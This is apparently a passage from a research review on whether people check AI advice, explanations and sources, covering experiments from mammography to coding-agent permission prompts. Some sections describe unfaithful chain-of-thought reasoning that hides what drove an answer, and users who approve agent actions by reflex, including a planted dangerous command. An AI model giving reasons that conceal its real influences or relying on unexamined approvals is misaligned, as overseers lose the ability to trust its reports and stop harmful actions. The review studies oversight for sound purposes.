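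Readers without the aid still missed more than half of the cancers the aid had not marked. So even if every reader had formed a fully independent opinion, most of the aid's omissions would not have surprised them. An independent opinion helps users catch wrong recommendations, but it fails on cases that are hard for both people and the machine.

An aid's effect can also depend on its user's skill. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed data on computer-aided mammography and found that the aid helped less discriminating readers but hindered more discriminating ones, a difference that an average over all readers would hide. One possible reason is that skilled readers working without the aid would have found more of the cancers it misses.

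### Errors that surprise people

People are much better at catching wrong recommendations that look wrong to them. In the intensive care simulation, Festor and colleagues asked all 38 doctors whether they would stop each recommended dose if the system were about to give it automatically. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the dangerous doses and 29% of the safe ones. They also wanted a second opinion after 57% of the dangerous recommendations and 36% of the safe ones. If those second opinions had always led to the right decision, the doctors and their colleagues would have stopped 92% of the dangerous doses.

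Nagendran and colleagues examined where 19 of these doctors looked. The doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommended dose was dangerous, 37% more than the 704 times when it was safe. The extra attention went almost entirely to the recommended dose. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times for dangerous doses and 75 times for safe ones, which was not a clear difference.

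The doctors may still have been more interested in explanations when a dose was dangerous. The researchers calculated afterwards that 19 doctors were too few to detect such a difference reliably. The rise from 75 for safe doses to 94 for dangerous ones is an increase of a quarter, and the 95% confidence intervals (59 to 90 and 77 to 111) are wide enough to allow for a substantial increase or almost none. Each patient's explanations were also identical for safe and dangerous advice, so a suspicious doctor who glanced at them would have found little reason to continue. Explanations that reflected the error might have held the doctors' attention for longer. The doctors must have caught the errors from the dose itself, so the explanations contributed little to the 83%.

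In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues found a similar but weaker response among people with less expertise. They asked 218 participants, about 40% of whom had experience as recruiters, to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate, from 0 to 100%, of how well the applicant suited the job. The estimates were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

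Participants' own ratings differed from the accurate estimates by 14.7 points on average and from the inaccurate ones by 26.9 points. They also found the inaccurate estimates less expected, and they trusted the algorithm less after seeing them. The researchers' statistical model attributed 5.3 points of the 12.3-point difference to this violation of expectations. (The model may overstate the role of surprise. Participants reported whether they had expected the estimate only after giving their own rating, and anyone who had just corrected an estimate would naturally call it unexpected.)

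The corrections were often incomplete. Participants who saw a low estimate tended to give a lower rating, even when they adjusted the estimate upwards. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the estimate acted as an anchor, a starting number that people adjust too little. A recruiter might notice that a score of 25 is too low for a good candidate, raise it to 45, and still rank the candidate below weaker ones. Studies that record only whether people accept or reject a recommendation would count this as a caught error.

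Both experiments used errors that people could hardly overlook. Nagendran and colleagues chose extreme doses, and warned that doctors might follow dangerous advice more often if it were less extreme. Hunsicker and colleagues tested errors of 20%, 30% and 40% in a small pilot study and chose the largest. Large errors are a sensible choice for studying how people respond to an error they can see, but we can infer little from the resulting catch rates about how often users would catch a dose that is 20% too high, which might fall within the range that different doctors would prescribe.

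### Does reading help people tell right advice from wrong?

An explanation helps people judge advice only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. If both rates rise by the same amount, the explanation has only made the advice more persuasive.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment on used-car prices, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, to judge whether the asking price in each of 16 advertisements was reasonable or too high. Three independent experts had already decided the correct answers. A language model looked at the photographs and specifications and gave advice that was right for 75% of the cars. Half the participants also saw written reasons for the advice.

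The researchers also varied how much detail the interface showed. Half of the participants saw only the overall advice, while the other half also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. The two verdicts agreed in half of the advertisements. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so participants could not use agreement to decide whether to accept it.

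The table gives the rates at which participants accepted right and wrong advice. The acceptance rate for wrong advice is 100% minus the reported rejection rate.

| What participants saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasons | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 |
| Written reasons | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 |
| Verdicts agree but are hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 8.3 |
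| Verdicts agree and are shown | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 |
| Verdicts disagree but are hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% | 15.0 |
| Verdicts disagree and are shown | 69.4% | 53.3% | 16.1 |

Written reasons clearly increased acceptance of right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. They had little effect on how often participants rejected wrong advice, which was 40.0% without reasons and 37.7% with them. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice grew by 2.4 points, but this could easily be chance. Mishra and colleagues therefore found no evidence that reasons helped people distinguish right advice from wrong, although a small benefit or harm remains possible.

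The participants' decisions still became more accurate, because most of the advice was right. For a choice between two answers,

accuracy = a × x + (1 − a) × y

where a is the share of advice that is right, x is the share of right advice that people accept, and y is the share of wrong advice that they reject. With a at 0.75, accuracy was 62.4% without reasons and 65.4% with them.

Now suppose that an explanation tells people nothing useful but raises acceptance by the same amount, k, for right and wrong advice. Accuracy then changes by

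a × k − (1 − a) × k = (2a − 1) × k.

A general increase in acceptance raises accuracy whenever the advice is right more than half the time. If the advice is right 75% of the time, a general increase of 10 points in acceptance adds 5 points to accuracy. An improvement in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that people learned anything from the explanation. In this experiment, a participant who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, but none of the four groups averaged that high. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes.

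Whether it helps for users to accept more recommendations also depends on what the errors cost. In the worked example, 29.6% of surprising proposals are wrong, and accepting a wrong one costs five times as much as rejecting a right one. Suppose a persuasive explanation led users to accept 100 surprising proposals they would otherwise have rejected, with the same error rate. About 30 would be wrong, costing $14,800, and the other 70 would save about $7,000. An explanation that improves average accuracy in one setting could therefore do harm in another, especially if people read it mainly when they are suspicious.

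The used-car experiment probably understates how much careful reading can help. Participants received a fixed payment whether or not they were right, and they got no feedback that could have taught them when the advice tended to fail. The interface kept each advertisement on the screen for at least 20 seconds, which left time to read the reasons, but the researchers didn't record whether anyone read them.

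The reasons the system gave may have been a bigger obstacle, because they described how it had assessed the car but added no new evidence about it. Someone who didn't know whether 90,000 kilometres was a lot for a six-year-old diesel still wouldn't know after reading that the system had rated the mileage acceptable. People who knew more about cars were more likely to reject the wrong advice, so catching errors depended at least partly on what participants already knew.

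Other studies mostly found similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, and a meta-analysis that found no further benefit from explanations once people had the AI's prediction. Schemmer and colleagues, however, found that showing factor weights led people to accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice. In Spillner and colleagues' study, switching rates varied with the style of explanation, but there was little evidence that reading explanations reliably helps people tell right advice from wrong.

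There are exceptions. In the maze studies, highlighted paths reduced overreliance because a path that crossed a wall was visibly wrong. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. In both cases, the explanations of wrong answers had visible flaws that the explanations of right answers did not.

### Reasons that persuade whether or not the advice is right

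In the job applicant experiment, explanations made people follow wrong advice more closely. Half of the participants saw a bar chart showing how work experience, education, grades, office software skills and English had affected each estimate. The charts made little difference when the estimates were accurate, but when the estimates were too low, participants with charts stayed closer to them than those without.

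Participants who had the charts found the wrong estimates no more surprising than participants who didn't, even though the charts should have made the errors easier to find. When an estimate was too low, the researchers also shifted the bars in the chart downwards. For one applicant, the chart counted the final grade and English skills against them, although the CV on the same page showed an above-average grade and fluent English.

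The charts made people feel that they understood the algorithm better. On average, they rated their understanding 3.04 out of 5 with the charts and 2.58 without. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of a trustworthy system, whatever it contains. The data fit equally well with the possibility that people read the bars, found them plausible and never checked them against the CV. Only a record of what participants looked at could show which account is right.

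This effect was small. Whether people had a chart accounted for about 3% of the variation in how far they departed from the wrong estimates. The analysis was also exploratory, although the researchers had noted before collecting data that explanations might convince people without informing them. The result is reasonable evidence that charts of this kind can mislead people, but it doesn't reliably show how much harm they do.

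Confirmation from a second source can also be persuasive, even if the source is not independent. In the used-car experiment, showing people that the photograph and specification verdicts agreed cut the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Both verdicts came from the same language model, so they could easily share a mistake. The size of the drop is uncertain because only eight advertisements combined wrong advice with verdicts that agreed.

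Showing people that the verdicts disagreed had almost no effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. They rejected 46.2% of it when the disagreement was hidden and 46.7% when they could see it. A conflict within the system's output apparently doesn't make people doubt the advice the way a conflict with their own opinion can. The interface didn't present disagreement as a possible warning, and the advice in this experiment was just as accurate when the verdicts disagreed. People might learn to use disagreement as a signal in a system where it did predict errors.

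Professionals who have already made up their minds may be harder to persuade. In the intensive care simulation, a researcher playing the nurse had up to three attempts to change each doctor's mind about a dangerous dose. Only 2 of the 38 doctors, both junior, dropped their objection and accepted the dose. The doctors had examined the patient and committed to a prescription, whereas most participants in the online experiments had less expertise and had not committed to an answer.

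### When the explanation draws attention away from the case

Reading an explanation takes time that users could spend examining the patient, CV or car they are judging. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who could see how a model reached its prediction were less likely to notice large errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest that these people concentrated on the model's reasoning and neglected the case itself.

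In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to record a change of this kind. Twelve ward managers or their assistants and four nurses at a German hospital considered an AI system's suggestions for improving a ward's shift plan, such as giving a named nurse a day off. Each decided on six suggestions without reasons and six with a brief reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

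When suggestions came with reasons, the median share of viewing time that participants spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the median share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Participants could use the shift plan to check whether a suggestion made sense, so reading the reasons may have replaced some of that checking. Rollwagen and colleagues interpret the change more favourably, as a sign that people had less need to check the plan by eye. Their measurements fit either interpretation, and the total time spent on the plan did not reliably fall.

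The reasons had no measurable effect on decisions. Participants accepted an average of 4.44 of the six suggestions without reasons and 4.50 with them, and were about equally confident both times. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't classify the suggestions as right or wrong, so it can't show whether reasons helped anyone catch a mistake. Reasons could have led people to accept more good suggestions and fewer bad ones without changing the total.

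### Why a reader can miss the error

The rule for reading explanations uses a single number, d, for the chance that reading exposes a wrong recommendation. It is easier to see why d is often low after breaking it into three steps:

d = v × n × r

where

- v is the chance that the error leaves a visible trace in the explanation;
- n is the chance that the reader notices the trace;
- r is the chance that a reader who notices it rejects the recommendation.

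Even if each step succeeds 80% of the time, d is only 51%, about the same as in the worked example. An explanation can therefore be fairly good in every respect and still leave about half of the errors undetected.

A real system can have a v close to zero, as the intensive care simulation did, if its errors come from missing information. Suppose a patient's record omits a kidney disease that makes a standard dose dangerous. The recommender would propose the standard dose, and a list of factor weights would show age, weight and blood pressure contributing as usual. The reasoning would look sound because it would fit the patient described in the record. Factor weights are more likely to reveal a mistake when the system has misused information that the reader can see, such as by counting a good grade against an applicant.

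The bar charts in the job applicant experiment contained visible traces of the error, so participants probably failed at a later step. They may not have noticed that the bars contradicted the CV, or they may have noticed and deferred to the algorithm. Expectations can also keep people from noticing, which may have happened to the pilots who remembered signs that had never appeared. People who do notice an error seem to reject the advice in most cases, as the students in Manzey and colleagues' study did.

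Readers can also mistake their own assumptions for part of an explanation. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person examined three types of explanation: factor weights, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if only one piece of information changed. They generally understood the explicit content of each explanation. But when they wanted to know something it didn't contain, they often made a plausible assumption without realising it.

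Some participants used the curves to judge which factors mattered most for the applicant's score, which the curves can't reliably show. Someone reading factor weights might similarly conclude that raising a figure that counted against an applicant would improve the score, but the weights don't show whether to raise or lower it. Giving participants more explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. In a later online study with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues found that participants became better at recognising unsupported conclusions when a chatbot told them what the explanation could not establish and offered another explanation that answered their question.

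Neither study tested whether people caught wrong recommendations, but the same habit could easily keep them from doing so. Someone who opens an explanation after a surprise usually wants to know whether the recommendation is right, but most explanations describe only how the system arrived at it. A pharmacist who reads that a patient's weight was the main reason for a high dose may assume that the system also considered the patient's kidney function and found no problem. If it did not, the pharmacist may understand the explanation fully and still approve the dose based on a false assumption.

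## Do people check the reasons and sources of chatbots and AI agents?

Most recommenders in these experiments gave a short answer about a case that users could judge for themselves. A chatbot is a recommender too, but people often turn to one because they don't know the answer. An AI agent also takes actions, such as editing files or running commands on a computer, while its user supervises.

### Asking without an answer in mind

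An expectation conflict can occur only when the user expects a particular answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may have no opinion, so neither a yes nor a no would surprise them. As in the worked example, a user without an expectation has more reason to check the answer than an experienced user does, but less prompting to do so.

In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 Americans to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). Participants then saw a verdict from a simulated AI fact-checking system, which was wrong half the time, and could change their ratings. Even when the system gave only a verdict that a statement was likely to be true or false, more than half of participants moved their rating towards it.

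Other participants saw reasons along with the verdict. These were either plausible or deliberately poor, such as remarks about cats in support of a claim about humans. The quality of the reasons made some difference, but often less than whether participants received a verdict at all. Participants had rated each statement first, so they had at least a weak opinion that the verdict could contradict. Sergeeva and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people with stronger opinions are less willing to accept an algorithm's advice, and that plausible advice can lead people to believe false information, especially if they know little about the subject.

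The study also shows why fluent reasons are hard to judge. To produce the plausible reasons, the researchers had ChatGPT write one argument that each statement was true and another that it was false, then showed participants one of the two. A reader who knows nothing about the subject may find either one convincing. For this reader, d in the rule for reading explanations would be low, although a nurse might quickly spot a mistake in the same text.

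Chatbots also tend to give their reasons and their answer in the same text, often with no separate panel to open, so anyone who reads the whole answer has read the reasons too. Researchers can still measure whether people look beyond the text, for instance by opening its sources.

### Is the displayed reasoning how the system reached its answer?

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When a chatbot displays these steps, users may take them for a record of how it reached the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output.

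One way to test whether a chain of thought is faithful is to plant a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when a note suggests C. The note changed the answer, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in steps, acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which reports this result, adds that reasoning models are still more faithful than other language models.

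The 20% figure applies only to hints, not to the faithfulness of all displayed reasoning. A chain of thought could omit the hint and still describe the rest of the process accurately. But *Lie to Me* (2026) cites another study that found frequent unfaithfulness in more natural settings, without planted hints.

Another test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted errors into models' chains of thought and examined whether the text that followed also went wrong. If a model reaches the same answer after a false step, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The paper found that the role of the reasoning varied with task difficulty, so even if a model's displayed steps matter on one question, a user can't assume they will matter on the next.

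Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. If a reader verifies every line of a chatbot's mathematical proof, the result is correct however the model found it. Most advice can't be checked this way. A model that ranks job applicants might be influenced by their names but mention only work experience in its written reasons, so even a careful manager would find no trace of the problem. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such explanations can give people unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails.

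### Trust, explanations and evidence in fact-checking

If an explanation may be unfaithful, people have more reason to compare the answer with its sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave people both explanations and sources and recorded which they used. The 208 participants, recruited through Prolific, each considered eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build.

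For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict (true or false), its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could click to read the documents the verdict was based on. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, such as a disagreement between the two documents. The third group saw no reasons, only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. The model was wrong about half the claims. Participants had up to five minutes to choose between using its prediction and doing more research.

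| What participants saw | Used the prediction when right | Used the prediction when wrong | Participants who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Participants distinguished right predictions from wrong ones fairly well, with a gap of 37 to 39 percentage points in every group. The written reasons made no clear difference to this, but people who had them were less likely to open all the evidence. Some apparently used the reasons in place of the documents. This did them little harm in this study, perhaps because the reasons quoted or summarised the documents and most people still opened at least one document.

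Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the model's output. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. "Do more research" was also an easy answer to give, because participants who chose it didn't have to do any research.

Participants also said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of decisions and the explanation in 51.8%. They named their own knowledge in only 20.3%, so they usually don't seem to have had much of an opinion for the model to contradict.

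After the last claim, participants answered a questionnaire about their trust in the system. Those who trusted it more had followed its predictions more often (r = .425). They also reported using its explanations slightly more often (r = .26) and the evidence less often (r = −.29). Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following predictions, 7% in using explanations and 8% in using evidence (the squares of these correlations).

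Users who trusted the system more reported using its explanations more, but they made less use of the evidence, which comes closer to verification. Trusting users may read the system's reasons with interest and accept them as an adequate check, while sceptical users compare the answer with the documents. A designer who counted only how often people read explanations might therefore mistake trusting users for careful ones.

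This account goes somewhat beyond the data, because the correlations concern what people said they used, not what they opened. Interface logs show that 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Many trusting participants must therefore have opened evidence that they later didn't count as a basis for their decisions. They may have skimmed it, or found that it agreed with the explanation and credited the explanation.

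The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since participants rated their trust only after the task. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust led to checking. Another said that the AI seemed less trustworthy if its decision contradicted the evidence, in which case checking came first and lowered trust. Both probably happened. The model was wrong half the time, so people who studied the evidence had more chances to lose trust in it than users of a usually correct recommender would.

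The paper's correlations between trust and following the advice also seem inconsistent. The correlation is .425 across all participants but −.35, −.17 and −.35 within the three groups. This can happen when groups have very different averages, but these groups had similar levels of trust and followed the advice about equally often. The within-group figures average −.29, the same as the overall correlation between trust and using evidence, so they may belong to that comparison and have been reported in the wrong place. The positive correlation is more plausible, but confirming it would require checking the original data.

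Participants reported using explanations in 55.5% of decisions when the model was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. These averages include the group whose "explanation" only restated the verdict. The result shows that people credit explanations more when the advice is right. It is weak evidence about when they read them, so it doesn't count much against the idea that people turn to explanations when something seems wrong. A participant who read an explanation, spotted a flaw and rejected the prediction might well say that the decision rested on the evidence, and several people said that the explanations had helped them notice errors in the AI's logic. Sun, a co-author of the study, includes the same finding in a doctoral thesis listed in November 2026, which is not a replication.

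### How often do people open the sources?

Outside experiments, people open very few of the sources behind AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025, these adults made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. They clicked a link in the summary in 1% of their visits to those pages.

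Pew's participants also clicked on ordinary results less often when Google showed a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one), and they were more likely to end their browsing session (26% compared with 16%). The summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because Google produced them more often for questions and long searches, some of which may need only a short answer. Pew also reconstructed the results pages by repeating the searches in April and recorded no more than three sources per summary, so it could have missed some clicks. But Pew is independent of Google and its participants were browsing as usual, so this is the best available evidence of what people do when nobody asks them to check.

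A low rate of clicking doesn't by itself show overreliance, since some answers, such as a film's release date, are hardly worth checking. Pew didn't measure trust or the accuracy of the summaries, so its data can't show how many unopened sources would have revealed a mistake.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked twelve undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from the July 2025 versions of nine chatbots, using questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The researchers did not mention the references. For every chatbot, participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even those from chatbots with less accurate references.

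A study of twelve students is too small to rank the chatbots, and tracking cursor movements misses anyone who reads a source's name without pointing at it. But larger experiments found similar rates. Warren and colleagues cite one in which people opened at least one source 22% to 28% of the time, and another in which they did so only about 7% of the time, even though the questions were about health.

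In the first of those experiments, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources, though most of them never opened one. Seeing sources may have made them think harder, or the names alone may have been informative, since the researchers had chosen reliable sources. In ordinary use, the presence of a citation is a poor guide to accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six AI models on questions about the news, with instructions to cite their sources. The models gave at least one web address in 84.7% to 98.3% of their responses, but citing sources was not associated with accuracy. If nearly every answer has a citation, a user can learn something from it only by reading the source.

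Participants in Warren and colleagues' study opened far more evidence than people did in any of these studies. A click opened the documents beside the claim, and the task was to evaluate the AI. Payment and instructions probably mattered too. In an early version that asked whether the claim was true, some people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the model, so the researchers changed the question to draw attention back to it. The difference between 1% and 64% is therefore too large and has too many possible causes to attribute to trust, but it does show that people can be willing to check sources when the task calls for it and the effort is small.

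### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

An agent may take dozens of actions to complete one request. By default, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve each action. A permission prompt shows what the agent is about to do, such as running a command that deletes a folder, and the agent waits for the user to answer yes or no.

A permission prompt lets users stop a harmful action before it happens, but only if they understand the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that developers must judge both what an operation will do and whether it belongs to the task they delegated. Deleting files could be sensible when cleaning up a project but a serious mistake when fixing a typo. Drawing on earlier research into phone permissions, the paper warns that a prompt doesn't ensure that users understand the request or consider its consequences.

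The most detailed figures on approval come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which defends the company's decision to replace most permission prompts with an automated check, reported that users approve 97% of the prompts. Anthropic takes this rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. But most of the commands are probably safe, so a user who studied every one might approve just as many.

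Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, so they don't simply agree to everything. Plans may be easier to object to than individual commands. Users know what they want the software to do and can see when a plan differs from it, but they may have no idea which command the agent should run next.

A better test of approval is to include a command that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after at least 50 other prompts.

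The monitoring experiments would lead us to expect this decline, since each tester saw a long run of harmless prompts and then a single failure. But people who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Developers protecting their own work would probably refuse more than 13.6%. The study is still a warning that a person can approve every action without examining any of them.

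### Watching and stepping in

Users can also let an agent work without asking for permission and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's records of Claude Code to examine how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had all the agent's actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

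Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

The figures are compatible with that view but don't establish it. Users have more opportunities to interrupt an agent that no longer stops for permission, while those who approve each action can refuse one instead. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. And users interrupt for many reasons. According to Anthropic's classification, which Claude carried out, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, stopped an agent that was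 slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Anthropic didn't report how many mistakes users failed to interrupt, so it's unclear whether the rise from 5% to 9% means that experienced users catch more of them.

Anthropic also suggests that the rise in automatic approval reflects steadily growing trust. But it didn't ask users how much they trusted the agent, and it acknowledges that some may just have changed the default setting to suit themselves. Fatigue is another possible explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that most developers considered supervising agents demanding, even when their workload had fallen. It offers two hypotheses for others to test, that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, and that those who watch the agent and interrupt it also pay less attention to individual requests.

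Approving each action and watching the agent work are suited to different mistakes. Approval can prevent a single dangerous act, such as sending a password to an outside website. It is less useful when every step looks harmless but the agent has misunderstood the goal. Someone watching can notice that the agent keeps repeating a failed repair or has begun to rewrite the wrong part of a program. But they have to be looking at the time, and a command may finish before they can react. Watching for a rare problem can also take a long time. In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

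Watching an agent work also depends on the user being surprised by something, so it has the same weakness as reading explanations only after a conflict. It works best for developers who know the program well and worst for people who use an agent because they can't write code.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start supervising an agent when they configure it and plan its work, and keep checking as it proceeds. Checking the result is especially important when code runs normally and looks like what the user wanted but contains mistakes, since neither a permission prompt nor a glance at the agent's progress is likely to reveal them. In an eye-tracking study cited in *Let the Agent Do It?*, developers reviewing code looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model and changed how they reviewed it, but they didn't review it more thoroughly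 overall.

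## Which designs get trusting users to check?

Designers have tried to remove people's reasons for not checking, such as the effort of reading or the lack of an independent opinion. Most of their experiments lasted an hour or less. Designers usually measured whether people accepted fewer wrong recommendations, and seldom measured whether people read more.

### Making people think before they accept

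Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, steps at the moment of decision that push a person to think analytically. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI recommendations. They suspected that people form a general view of how good the AI is and act on that, rarely weighing each explanation.

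The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one lower in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared immediately, with an explanation of how much each replacement would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar its flavour was.

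Three other designs delayed or withheld the suggestion: a two-step workflow, a 30-second wait while the AI supposedly processed the image, and a button that hid the suggestion and explanation until participants clicked it. The table combines these three designs because they produced similar results. The percentages are for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forced-thought designs |
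|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rated complexity of the system (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance and more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. But people without AI did much better on the same meals. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points among users of the ordinary designs, and the designs that forced people to think recovered 19 of those points.

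Accuracy across all meals rose by only one point. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point gain on those would by itself have added almost five points overall. This implies that people chose correctly less often when the AI was right (about 67% of the time, compared with 72%). The forced-thought designs therefore made people somewhat more sceptical of good suggestions too. They still helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones, because acceptance of wrong suggestions fell by more (16 points).

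Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that people liked the more effective designs less, though the evidence is mixed. Participants found the forced-thought designs more complex, but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system often were only slightly lower, and both differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is a correlation in which people did best on wrong suggestions with designs they trusted and liked less.

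The dislike of forced thought came mainly from people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy mental effort. Among participants above the median, forced thought reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%, but also reduced their trust in the system and their wish to use it. Among those below the median, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, though this could be due to chance, and their ratings of trust and wish to use the system did not clearly change. Buçinca and colleagues worried that such designs would mostly help people who already did better at the task.

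The two-step workflow gives users an expectation before they see the recommendation, so a wrong recommendation can contradict it. This experiment could not isolate that advantage. The workflow therefore suits people who have stopped forming their own view, and those whose expectations have drifted towards what the system usually proposes. It can't help when users would have made the same error alone.

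The main drawback of having users answer first is that they must do the whole task themselves on every case, which many organisations buy a recommender to avoid. Users who know a recommendation is coming may also put little effort into their own answer, as the mammogram readers may have done. More effort can also be a problem, since people in the student-prediction experiment who thought longer about their first answer were less likely to switch.

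A compulsory wait is easier to build, but it slows everyone down. For someone who handles 40 cases an hour, a 30-second wait on each would cut that to 30, unless they could use the wait to study the case.

### Asking questions about the AI's plan

A user can't easily write their own version of a long document before seeing the AI's draft. Many AI tools show a plan of the steps they will take, but users may accept the plan as readily as the draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would make people examine it.

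In their online experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a mistake, such as a missing or illogical step, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither. All participants then wrote feedback for the AI tool, and the researchers compared this feedback with the planted mistakes.

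People who answered the assumption questions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. These two groups differed clearly from each other, but neither differed clearly from the people who answered no questions. This comparison shows that the wording of a question matters, but not that either kind is better than asking no questions. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance".

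A statistical model in the same paper that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks appears to reverse the result, with the assumption questions leading to the least accurate feedback. But it also reverses the raw difference between tasks, making faulty plans look easier to judge than sound ones. The most likely explanation is that the model was set up to count inaccurate feedback as a success. If so, its results favour the assumption questions over no questions, but confirming this would require the original data.

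Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people work through the tasks while thinking aloud. Five began by looking mainly at the draft. The questions often led participants to examine steps of the plan they had not yet looked at and to return to the task's source material. These sessions are better evidence of a change in checking than the error rates, because the researchers could see people inspect the plan and verify it against the source material.

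Participants reported that the questions added little to their workload, although some interviewees found the what-if questions tiring. One said they were "more mental work than I expected". Online participants rated the two sets together as more helpful than either set alone, but the combination didn't clearly reduce overreliance. Designers who choose prompts by asking users which ones help could easily pick ones that don't reduce overreliance.

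Assumption questions can also fail to reveal problems in a plan. The same language model, GPT-4o, wrote both the plans and the questions, so it could overlook the same problem in both. And because every question concerned a step in the plan, a user could answer them all without noticing that an essential step was missing.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

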